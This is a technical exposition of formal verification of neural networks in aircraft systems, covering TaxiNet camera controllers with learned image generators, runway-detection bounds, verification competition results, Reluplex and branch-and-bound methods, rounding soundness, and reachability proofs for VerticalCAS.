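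In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues tried such regions on a Boeing network that takes colour images of 255 by 255 pixels and classifies obstacles as vehicles, people or unfamiliar objects. They chose 20 images that the network classified correctly and gave the verifier two hours for each.

| ε | Proved | Counterexample found | No verdict |
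|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proofs in the first two rows cover very little. A typical camera records 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest change it can register is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network uses that scale, the original image is the only one in each region at 0.0001 or 0.001 that such a camera could record. At 0.01, where each pixel can shift by two levels, the verifier proved nothing.

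Proofs at 0.0001 took about 42 minutes on average. The same verifier took less than a second per query for another Boeing network, whose eight inputs are the positions, headings and speeds of two vehicles. Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that perception systems need richer specifications than local robustness.

Pixel regions are more useful for studying deliberate interference. Earlier researchers found sequences of small pixel changes that made TaxiNet steer off the runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues point out that such a search gives no guarantee when it finds no such sequence, and that it misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks.

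### A generator in place of the camera

What the camera sees depends on where the aircraft is, which way it points, and what the runway and the light look like at that moment. An engineer can state ranges for the first two. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a generator, to turn an aircraft state into a plausible image. It also takes two latent variables, which are numbers with no assigned meaning that account for everything else in the picture. If s is the state (p, θ), z the pair of latent variables, G the generator and C the controller, the joined network is

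h(s, z) = C(G(s, z))

The 128 pixels are now an internal layer of a larger network that has only four inputs, and its input region is an ordinary box:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| cross-track position p | −11 to 11 m |
| heading error θ | −30 to 30 degrees |
| each latent variable | −0.8 to 0.8 |

The 10,000 training images came from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They showed views from states spread evenly over these ranges, all on one 200-metre stretch of a runway. The latent variables were meant to capture differences along that stretch, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

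The generator was one half of a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). The other half, the discriminator, receives an image and a state and outputs the probability that the image came from the simulator. Training adjusts the discriminator to make these probabilities more accurate, and adjusts the generator to raise the probability that the discriminator assigns to the generator's images. The discriminator is not needed after training.

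Most verifiers work best on plain ReLU networks, but good image generators are more complicated. Katz, Corso and colleagues first trained a complicated generator, then trained a plain one with four hidden layers of 256 units to copy its images. They also tried training a plain generator directly against the discriminator, but it produced only views of the gaps between centreline dashes. This common fault, called mode collapse, happens when a generator produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator accepts. A proof using this generator would not have covered any view containing a dash.

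The latent variables originally ran from −1 to 1. In the first verification results, images near the ends of that range often had visible defects, so the researchers cut the range to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the possible latent pairs. Removing unrealistic images is reasonable, but changing a region after seeing the results could also remove realistic images on which the controller fails. The researchers checked for this with the test of generator quality described below and found no significant loss.

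### What the proof established

The researchers divided the ranges of p and θ into 128 parts each, giving 16,384 cells of about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier bounded the smallest and largest steering angles over every state in the cell and every allowed latent pair. The researchers used these bounds to compute which cells the aircraft could enter next, and repeated the step to follow the aircraft over time.

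They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 m of the centreline, from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. They also proved that, from anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

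The second result does not imply the first. An aircraft that starts at the runway's edge, travelling at 5 m/s and pointing 10 degrees outwards, moves about 0.9 m sideways in a second, so it briefly leaves the runway before it turns back.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, repeated the second analysis with a tighter overestimate of the aircraft's possible positions. The final region shrank from 661 cells (4% of the grid) to 240 (1.5%).

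Both analyses let the latent variables take any allowed value at every step. They therefore cover misleading appearances that last for the whole run, such as a long skid mark, as easily as brief ones, if the generator can produce them. This avoids the problem of correlated errors, which weakened the probability estimates in the previous section.

### Whether the generator covers real images

Let P(s, e) be the image that the real camera takes in state s and environment e, where e stands for the light, the weather and the runway surface. The proof carries over to the real aircraft if, for every s and e in service, some allowed z satisfies

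G(s, z) = P(s, e)

Extra images from the generator only make the proof harder to obtain. Images the generator misses are dangerous because the proof does not cover how the controller responds to them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

Katz, Corso and colleagues tested coverage by measuring what they call recall, the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of an image the generator can produce. For each training image, an optimiser finds the closest such image by Euclidean distance between pixel values. A distance of 1 means that one pixel changes from white to black, or that all 128 pixels change by about 0.09. The generator trained by copying came much closer to the training images than the one with mode collapse. Its worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle, in a state near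 the limit of the range.

This test is good for comparing generators, but it is weak evidence that a generator covers the conditions met in service. It reuses the training images, so it can't reveal conditions missing from them. Katz, Corso and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work, so the proof does not cover fog or low sun. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what matters for steering, since a faint change across the whole picture can produce the same distance as a missing piece of centreline.

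Even a close match leaves a gap, because an image at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest generated one is still outside the proved set. Adding noise to the generator's output would close it. If the property holds for

C(G(s, z) + δ) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

then it holds for every training image within a distance r of a generated one. Katz, Corso and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of variation in this way. The cost is that the noise adds 128 inputs to the four.

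The proof can hold without a matching picture, provided that the steering angle for the real image lies between the smallest and largest angles that the verifier found for that cell. An engineer could check this on new images, including images from a real camera, by running the controller on each one and counting how often the angle falls outside the interval. The check takes little computation and measures the output that steers the aircraft, but it covers only the conditions represented in the images.

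More latent variables could widen the coverage, but Cai and colleagues expect them to require verification methods that scale better. They also tried a harder case, a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, with 24 times as many pixels as TaxiNet. For one controller, their best analysis proved 2,669 of 10,000 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided, while simulation showed the rest to be unsafe. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) continues research on learned image models. A world model is a learned model of what a system will observe, and "stochastic" means that the same state can lead to different observations.

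### Geometric camera models

Geometry can replace some of what a generator has to learn. In the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the side of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears in the image at

(fX/Z, fY/Z)

where f is the focal length. Given the camera's height and the positions of the painted lines, this formula determines where each line appears for any position of the aircraft. No training images are involved, so nobody has to ask whether they were representative.

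A flat runway allows a further shortcut. A homography is the transformation that turns one picture of a flat surface into the view from another camera position. It moves the pixel at (u, v) to

((h₁u + h₂v + h₃)/(h₇u + h₈v + h₉), (h₄u + h₅v + h₆)/(h₇u + h₈v + h₉))

where the nine numbers h₁ to h₉ depend on how the camera moved. An engineer can start from one photograph, with its real texture and markings, and define the region as a range of camera movements.

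*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) includes an aviation test of this kind, with a network that decides whether a runway is visible. To keep verification feasible, the researchers shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a runway as visible if it filled more than 25 pixels and as absent if it filled less than one, and they dropped the images in between. The dropped images include the first moments when a runway comes into view, which matter on a real approach. Even on the clearer images that remained, the network missed 26 of 187 runways (14%) and reported a runway in 36 of 469 images without one. The properties to verify all start from images that the network classified correctly, so a proof shows that a correct answer stays correct when the camera moves, but it doesn't cover the runways that the network missed.

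The range of movement can also be very small. Ladner and colleagues describe MetaRoom, a competition test with indoor images, in which the camera moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. A taxiing aircraft covers that distance in two millionths of a second. The test records only each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement, so its regions are boxes that include combinations of pixel values that no camera movement produces.

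Geometry determines where a line appears but not how bright it is, or whether rubber marks or glare hide it. Cai and colleagues consider geometric models accurate but unsuited to complex scenes. A combination may work better. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) applies generative models with a geometric basis to pose estimation, the calculation of the camera's position and orientation from an image.

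### Bounds on the estimate instead of the image

TaxiNet's images affect the aircraft only through the estimates of p and θ. If the estimates are wrong by eₚ and e_θ, the steering angle is wrong by

−(0.74eₚ + 0.44e_θ)

With errors of up to 1 m and 2 degrees, that is at most 1.6 degrees. An analyst can then treat the perception network as a sensor with an error bound, and the number of pixels no longer matters. Lin, Pinto and Bansal took this approach to taxiing in the study described earlier. However, the bound has to come from test images, so the analyst must ask whether the test set, rather than the generator, covers the images the camera will capture.

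Such bounds are well suited to landing by camera. A network typically draws a box around the runway in each image, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from it, so an error in the box affects the guidance. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses conformal prediction to add a margin around the box, so that the wider box contains the true one with a chosen probability. The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a percentage of the box's size.

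The choice between them depends on distance. The estimated distance to a runway of known width is inversely proportional to its width in the image. If the runway appears 400 pixels wide, an error of 5 pixels changes the estimate by about 1%. If it appears 20 pixels wide, the same error makes the estimate 20% too short or 33% too long. A 10% margin would be 40 pixels at the first width and 2 pixels at the second. The 2-pixel margin is sufficient only if the detector's errors shrink as the runway appears smaller, which an engineer can check by measuring the errors separately at each distance.

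The guarantee requires exchangeable images, but successive images from one approach are not exchangeable because they share the same weather and runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a system that calculates the uncertainty of each prediction during flight. Such a system can widen its bound in poor visibility, but it may underestimate the uncertainty in conditions absent from the training data.

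Outsiders often can't find out which conditions the data include. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of runway images for landing research, reports that published landing systems typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator. Their developers rarely describe in detail the operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions under which the system is meant to work. Without that description, a reader can't tell whether a 99% margin applies to night landings or wet runways. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), assurance for a neural network in practice often depends mainly on its results on test data held back from training, so it matters even more which conditions those data include.

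### The size of problem that verifiers can solve

The 2026 verification competition included camera problems of very different sizes. The table gives the results of the best tool on each.

| Test | What varies within a region | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | aircraft state and two latent variables | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| cGAN | distance to a car and four latent variables | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
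| MetaRoom | pixels, within limits set by a tiny camera movement | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| VGGNet16 | between one pixel and all the pixels of a photograph | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | pixels of an image | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |

LinearizeNN uses the joined TaxiNet network, with latent variables from −0.8 to 0.8. It comes from ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, who replaced the network with a set of simple linear formulas, each valid in one part of the input region. Every instance asks whether the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula:

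Ax + b + L ≤ h(x) ≤ Ax + b + U

Here x contains the four inputs, A and b define the formula, and L and U are the margins. A proof confirms that the formula can safely replace the network in later calculations, but it does not by itself show that the aircraft stays on the runway.

Nine tools solved all 60 instances. One of them, SobolBox, searches for counterexamples and reports "proved" when its search suggests there are none, but its developer describes those verdicts as unsound. The other eight use methods that can prove the 59 properties. Verification is therefore no longer the obstacle for a generator of TaxiNet's size, and the main uncertainty is whether the generator covers real images. The cGAN test has only one more input but is harder because its images are at least 32 by 32 pixels and its largest network has 68 million parameters.

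On the Collins Aerospace test, four tools found counterexamples in all six instances. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that two tools had already done so a year earlier. A tool can refute a property by finding a single bad image, without examining the rest of the region, whereas a proof has to account for all of it. These results therefore don't show that verifiers can handle 1.2 million inputs in general. Because all six properties are false, the test can't show whether any tool could prove one. The VGGNet16 proofs are better evidence about scale, although some of those regions vary only a few pixels.

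The competition report doesn't describe the Collins Aerospace properties. They probably come from *Benchmark: Object Detection for Maritime Search and Rescue* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a detector for people and objects at sea. The detector belongs to the YOLO family, which finds and labels all the objects in an image in one pass. The input regions vary the pixels around each object. A counterexample in such a region may be noise that no camera would record, so someone has to look at the image before treating the counterexample as a fault. Kirov and colleagues mention a more meaningful change, turning a red life jacket blue, but defining that region would require software that identifies exactly which pixels belong to the jacket.

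For detectors of practical size, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, give only a probabilistic guarantee that an object does not disappear from the results. They estimate the range of the network's outputs under random changes to the image, then formally verify, for every output in that range, the step that discards overlapping boxes. The guarantee therefore depends on the chosen distribution of changes. If that distribution contains only pixel noise, the guarantee does not cover fog or glare, and neither does one based on a fixed pixel region.

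## Running the verifier and reading its answer

After choosing a region, an engineer gives the verifier two files, one containing the network and the other the property. Most verifiers then compute limits that the output cannot exceed anywhere in the region. If every output within those limits is acceptable, the property holds.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

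h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so the property "y is at most 0.6" is true. Nobody can sketch the output of a network with five inputs and 300 units this way, so a verifier needs another method.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. If x is between −1 and 1, h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.5. Combining h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0 gives the bound y ≤ 1, which is too loose to prove the property. No input produces this combination, because h₁ is 1 only at x = 1, where h₂ is 0.5. Interval bounds ignore that both units depend on the same x, and in a network with six layers the looseness builds up from layer to layer.

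A linear relaxation keeps that connection by enclosing each unit between straight lines in x. Over this range, h₁ never rises above the line 0.5x + 0.5, and h₂ never falls below the line s(x − 0.5) for any slope s between 0 and 1. Substituting both lines gives

y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − 2s(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2s)x + 0.5 + s

A straight line reaches its maximum at one end of the range, so only x = −1 and x = 1 need checking. With s = 1 the bound is 3, which is worse than the interval bound. With s = 0 the bound is 1, and with s = 0.25, the best choice, it is 0.75. All three bounds are valid, but none is low enough, so a tool that stopped here would return "unknown".

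The remaining step is to split h₁ into its two cases. If h₁ is inactive, x is at most 0, both units output 0, and y is 0. If h₁ is active, x is between 0 and 1 and h₁ is exactly x, so it needs no relaxation. The bound becomes x − 2s(x − 0.5), which equals 0.5 for every x when s = 0.5. Both cases stay below 0.6, which proves the property without splitting h₂. Interval bounds can also prove it if the tool keeps halving the range of x wherever the bound exceeds 0.6, but that takes six pieces instead of two. The gap widens quickly with more inputs, since splitting each of five inputs into six would make 7,776 pieces.

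### How Reluplex searches

If a tool knew which of the 300 units were active, each output of an ACAS Xu network would be a linear function of the inputs, and the problem would be easy. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression

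1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can therefore encode a long list of conditions of the form "a or b or c", and finding an input that satisfies them all is a classic hard problem.

Reluplex, their verifier, is designed to avoid most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that keeps a trial value for every variable and adjusts any that fall outside their limits. Reluplex stores each unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from the value the input implies. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the two-unit network from the first section, whose output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The query is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5.

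1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two units, so the first unit's output also becomes 0.5.
3. The first unit's input is still 0, which does not match an output of 0.5, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
4. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, which matches its output of 0.

All the conditions now hold, so x = 0.5 satisfies the query, and Reluplex found it without splitting any unit. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the limits on other variables, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled the rest. When a contradiction appears, Reluplex can trace it to the split that caused it and abandon every later split at once.

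General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex, which solved each of eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks in at most 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three of the queries in a second each but reached the four-hour limit on each of the other five. It failed whenever a query required case splits, according to its logs. Of four general logic solvers, two solved two queries each and two solved none.

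### Branch and bound

The leading tools now combine linear relaxation with splitting, as in the hand calculation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how α,β-CROWN does this. The tool first writes the property as F(x) > 0. For property 5, which requires "strong right" to be the best advisory, F could be the smallest gap between another advisory's score and the score for "strong right". The tool then computes a linear lower bound for F over the whole input box:

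F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b

The tool minimizes the right-hand side by taking the lower limit of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each input with a negative one. If the minimum is above zero, the box is verified. If not, the tool splits the box and repeats the calculation on the parts, where the relaxations are tighter. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once, which is a large advantage over Reluplex's mostly sequential search.

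The α in the name refers to adjustable slopes like s in the example, which the tool tunes automatically. The β refers to a way of including the conditions from earlier splits in the bound. Some other tools follow the whole set of possible values through the network layer by layer, but they also split the problem when their bounds are inconclusive.

### The ten properties in 2017 and 2026

Reluplex took 394,517 seconds, or more than four and a half days, to prove property 1 on 41 networks. Across all ten properties, the runs that finished took about ten days.

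In the 2026 verification competition, each tool had 116 seconds per instance (one property on one network), so all 186 ACAS Xu instances could fit within six hours. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and no answer scored zero. Under these rules, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. That threshold is a sensible deterrent in a contest but far below the reliability aviation needs. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report.

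| Tool | Proved | Violated | Decided, out of 186 | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck (each) | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 | 1 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 179 | 0 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 178 | 3 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 157 | 0 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 118 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 | 0 |
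| Agate | 85 | 0 | 85 | 46 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties, so splitting accounts for most of the remaining proofs. SobolBox's "proved" verdicts rest only on a search, so they are not proofs. SobolBox was right about all 115 properties here, but received two penalties in the 21 instances of the cGAN camera test.

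The next table compares Reluplex with PyRAT, one of the three tools that gave a definite answer in every case. PyRAT's times exclude its start-up time of about 7.5 seconds.

| Property | Reluplex, average per network | PyRAT, per network | Verdicts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 hours, with 4 timeouts | about 2 s | proved on 45 |
| 2 | 38 minutes | usually about 1 s, at most 25 s | proved on 6, violated on 39 |
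| 3 | 11 minutes | about 1 s | proved on 42, violated on 3 |
| 4 | 5 minutes | about 1 s | proved on 42, violated on 3 |
| 5 | 5.4 hours | 3 s | proved |
| 6 | 50 hours | 10 s | proved |
| 7 | timed out | 2 s | violated |
| 8 | 11 hours | 1 s | violated |
| 9 | 28 hours | 2 s | proved |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 2 s | proved |

Ladner and colleagues number the instances but don't name the property each one tests, so this table is based on the assumption that the instances are ordered by property. The totals are consistent with that assumption, as are the violations of properties 3 and 4, which occur in exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out in 2017.

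α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 7 in 0.37 seconds, showing that the network can recommend a strong turn despite a large vertical separation. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) mentions that an earlier verifier needed 1.7 hours for this property.

Part of the speed-up comes from better hardware. Developers have also had years to practise on these public instances, and they choose their tools' settings. Another of the competition's tests better indicates how well the tools cope with unfamiliar networks. Its designers rewrote existing networks, including some from ACAS Xu, into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances in that test, and PyRAT solved 94.

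### Acting on the answer

The raw output can be misread because the property file describes a counterexample. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and the property is violated, while "unsat" means that the property is proved.

After a "violated" result, the first step is to convert the counterexample back to feet and radians, check that it lies in the input region, and run it through the software intended for the aircraft. This quickly catches false alarms. ACT's three penalties were on properties 5, 9 and 10, which several other tools proved, so its counterexamples were almost certainly invalid. Agate's penalties came from a late bug in the step that writes out counterexamples.

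If the violation is real, someone has to judge whether the state could occur in flight. This is especially important for property 7, because its input region includes impossible states, such as a distance of zero. An engineer could exclude such states and run the verifier again. If it then finds a counterexample in a plausible encounter, the network has a significant problem.

If a property fails on nearly every network, the property itself may be wrong. In the competition's 50 monotonicity tests on ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a violation every time. The underlying policy may not be monotonic, as is the case for VerticalCAS.

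When the error is in the network, developers can retrain it with more examples from around the counterexample. Retraining changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply. Repeating all the proofs would have taken Reluplex ten days or more, but PyRAT can run all 186 instances in under half an hour, most of it start-up time. Developers can therefore routinely verify the network after each round of training.

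A developer can also shrink the region to the part where the property holds, but the system then needs another way to choose an advisory in the rest. Splitting the region and verifying each piece separately shows where the property stops holding. In the hand-worked network, the property "y is at most 0.4" is false, and a single counterexample at x = 0.5 doesn't show how far the violation extends. Runs on smaller pieces would show that the property holds up to x = 0.4 and again from x = 0.6, so it fails in only a tenth of the range.

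An "unknown" result means that the tool could not decide, within its time limit, whether the network satisfies the property. On property 2 for network N₃,₃, five of the thirteen tools found a proof, in 13 to 67 seconds, and the others found none. An engineer who gets this result should allow more time, try a different tool, or split the region to see which pieces remain undecided, and should treat those pieces as unproved until a tool decides them. Larger networks still produce many unknown results. In a trial on six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN reached no verdict on 2,994 of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each.

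### Rounding errors

Most verification methods are sound in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can make a close result wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in single precision too. Two processors that add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders can therefore compute slightly different scores from the same network file.

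Katz and colleagues used double-precision arithmetic in their verifier, Reluplex, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 main steps of the simplex method, Reluplex measured the accumulated error and, if it exceeded one millionth, rebuilt its equations from the originals. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

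For property 2, Reluplex reported counterexamples on 35 of 36 networks in 2017, but the 2026 results for the same networks contain 34 violations and two proofs. One of the 35 counterexamples was therefore probably false. Rounding errors may be the cause, since Jia and Rinard cite a report that they occasionally led Reluplex to produce false counterexamples.

An engineer can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof gives no input to test. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that verifiers produce false proofs in practice. They searched efficiently for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claim that a network was robust. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results.

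A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, though in the competition it ran on a machine with a graphics processor. Rounding bounds this way covers only the verifier's arithmetic, and the aircraft's computer rounds as well. If rounding can change any score by up to d, the proof should show that the required advisory wins by more than 2d, since its score and a rival's could shift in opposite directions. In the hand-worked network, "y is at most 0.6" has a margin of 0.1, which is ample. "y is at most 0.5" is also true, but it has no margin, so any upward error would break it.

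Rounding used to cause disputes in the competition too. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. For example, the first section's property "y is at most 1 for x between −1 and 1" is true, but an input of 1.00001 gives an output of 1.00001.

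In 2026 a counterexample's input had to lie strictly inside the region. The organisers ran the input through a fixed version of standard software and checked the output. If the output missed the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the counterexample could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the result in cases very close to the border still depends on the chosen software.

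### Bugs and mismatched code

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs. Competition results reveal a false "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on 26 networks trained to give wrong outputs at chosen points and correct ones at most other inputs, so that ordinary searches would miss the errors. These 206 planted counterexamples exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

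According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in the 2025 competition's version had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid mistakes by never reporting "proved". The 2026 version seems to include true properties too, because five tools each proved 14 of the 60 instances without disagreement. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this test, and α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the test, received one. A penalty can mean a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

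Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It finished second overall and received no penalties on the main track's 3,373 instances, a better record than several older tools have. An untested type of network could still trigger a bug.

A proof certificate would reduce the need to trust the verifier. The tool would write out its reasoning, and a much simpler program would check it. For the hand-worked network, the certificate could be two lines:

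if x ≤ 0, then y = 0
if x ≥ 0, then y ≤ x − 2 × 0.5 × (x − 0.5) = 0.5

The checker would confirm that the two cases cover the whole range, that 0.5 is an allowed slope, and that the arithmetic is right. It could use exact fractions, which would also remove the verifier's rounding errors. Certificates for real networks would be long, since Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network to prove property 1, but a program can check a list of that length. Katz and colleagues named such proofs as future work in 2017, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a long-term goal.

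Even a correct proof applies only to the network in the file that was verified. The aircraft runs a version translated for its own processor, along with code that scales the inputs, selects one of the 45 networks and picks the lowest score. If a programmer swapped the scaling constants for the two speeds, the proof would still hold for the file but not for the aircraft. Running both versions on the same large set of inputs would expose this mistake, but could miss one that affects only a few inputs.

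### Checking every point on a grid

For networks with few inputs, it is possible to avoid most of these problems by making the number of inputs finite. In their 2021 paper, Jia and Rinard add a step in front of the network that rounds each input to the nearest point on a grid. With evenly spaced points, a step size s and an offset b, the rounded value is

q(x) = round((x − b)/s) × s + b

The network then receives only grid points, so running it on all of them is a complete proof. This requires no relaxation or splitting, and if the runs use the aircraft's own software and processor, they will have the same rounding errors as in flight.

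Jia and Rinard could not obtain the training data for the original 45 networks, so they trained two of their own on tables from a modified version of HorizontalCAS. The grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 relative headings and four values for each of the two speeds, for a total of 860,672 points. Running the smaller network on every point took 0.38 seconds, and running the larger one took 0.87 seconds. A verifier can reuse these results to check any number of properties. For property 9 alone, they checked 60 points in 0.002 seconds, whereas ReluVal, a conventional verifier, took 171 seconds on the larger network. The rounding step slowed the network by about 2%.

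The 60 points are the grid points inside the property's region, but some inputs in the region round to points outside it. The region extends to a bearing of −0.4 rad, and the nearest grid value to that edge is −0.471 rad. About 3% of the region rounds to that value, so a full proof needs another 30 points. Jia and Rinard's definition includes them, and checking them would take almost no time.

The grid's bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees before it reaches the network. The network also no longer fills in values between grid points, which makes it in effect a compressed lookup table. Jia and Rinard consider this loss of precision acceptable because the original table performed well in simulation with the same kind of rounding. Halving the grid spacing for every input would halve the maximum shift but produce about 32 times as many points, which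 the smaller network could process in around 12 seconds on their workstation.

An aircraft's computer would be slower. At 30 runs per second, the rate needed to handle 30 intruders, it would take eight hours to check one network on the original grid and 15 days to check 45. That is still practical for a check that developers repeat only when the network or its software changes. The method can't be used for camera images, because TaxiNet's 128-pixel input would have 2¹²⁸ possible images even if each pixel could only be black or white.

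## Proving that the aircraft stay apart over time

A network can satisfy an open-loop property at every step and still steer the aircraft into a collision. Suppose a verifier has proved that, when an intruder is ahead, the network always scores some turn better than "clear of conflict". A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy that property. At 200 ft/s, an ownship moves about 1,900 ft to the side if it holds a strong left turn for 20 seconds, but only about 100 ft if it alternates, which is less than the 500 ft needed to avoid an NMAC.

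A proof of separation has to analyze the network and the aircraft together, because each advisory changes the ownship's path, which changes the next second's inputs, and those inputs determine the next advisory. Researchers either follow this loop forwards to find every position the aircraft could reach, or work backwards from collisions to see whether any encounter leads to one.

### Following an encounter forwards

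Julian and Kochenderfer applied the forward method to VerticalCAS, the simplified system that recommends climbs and descents. They considered only intruders in level flight, so each of the nine networks needs just three inputs: the intruder's relative altitude h, the ownship's climb rate v, and the time τ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The analysis has five steps:

1. Divide the ranges of the three inputs into 653,600 cells, with smaller cells where the aircraft are close in altitude.
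2. For each cell and each network, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in the cell. This took 52.5 million queries but only 5.5 hours of processor time.
3. Mark every cell with the maximum τ, 40 seconds, as reachable, because an encounter could start in any of them.
4. For each reachable cell and each advisory possible in it, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps that area. Also mark the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range, because an intruder could arrive from above or below.
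5. Repeat step 4 until a reachable cell contains an NMAC or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If a is the ownship's acceleration, the calculation in step 4 is

h′ = h − v − ½a
v′ = v + a

Suppose the intruder is 200 to 210 ft above, the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s, and it responds to a "descend" advisory with an acceleration of −12.2 ft/s². One second later, the intruder is between 204.1 and 216.1 ft above. If cells in this area are 10 ft high, that range overlaps two of them, so the analysis treats everything from 200 to 220 ft as possible. This rounding adds states that the aircraft can't reach, and the excess builds up over dozens of steps. A proof of safety is still valid, because the marked cells include every real path. But if the analysis finds a reachable NMAC, the rounding may have caused it, so the method can't prove that a system is unsafe.

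Random sampling could replace the verifier in step 2, but it might miss an advisory, and missing even one could make the analysis overlook a path to a collision. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) compares the two methods on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The verifier found 344,127 combinations of cell and action. Sampling 100 points in each cell took more than twice as long and missed one combination.

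For VerticalCAS, the forward method proved that the aircraft are at least 390 ft apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The intruder might then fly alongside at the same speed, so vertical separation may have to last indefinitely. The set of reachable cells stopped changing after another 29 seconds. Any further step would give the same set, so the proof holds for all later times.

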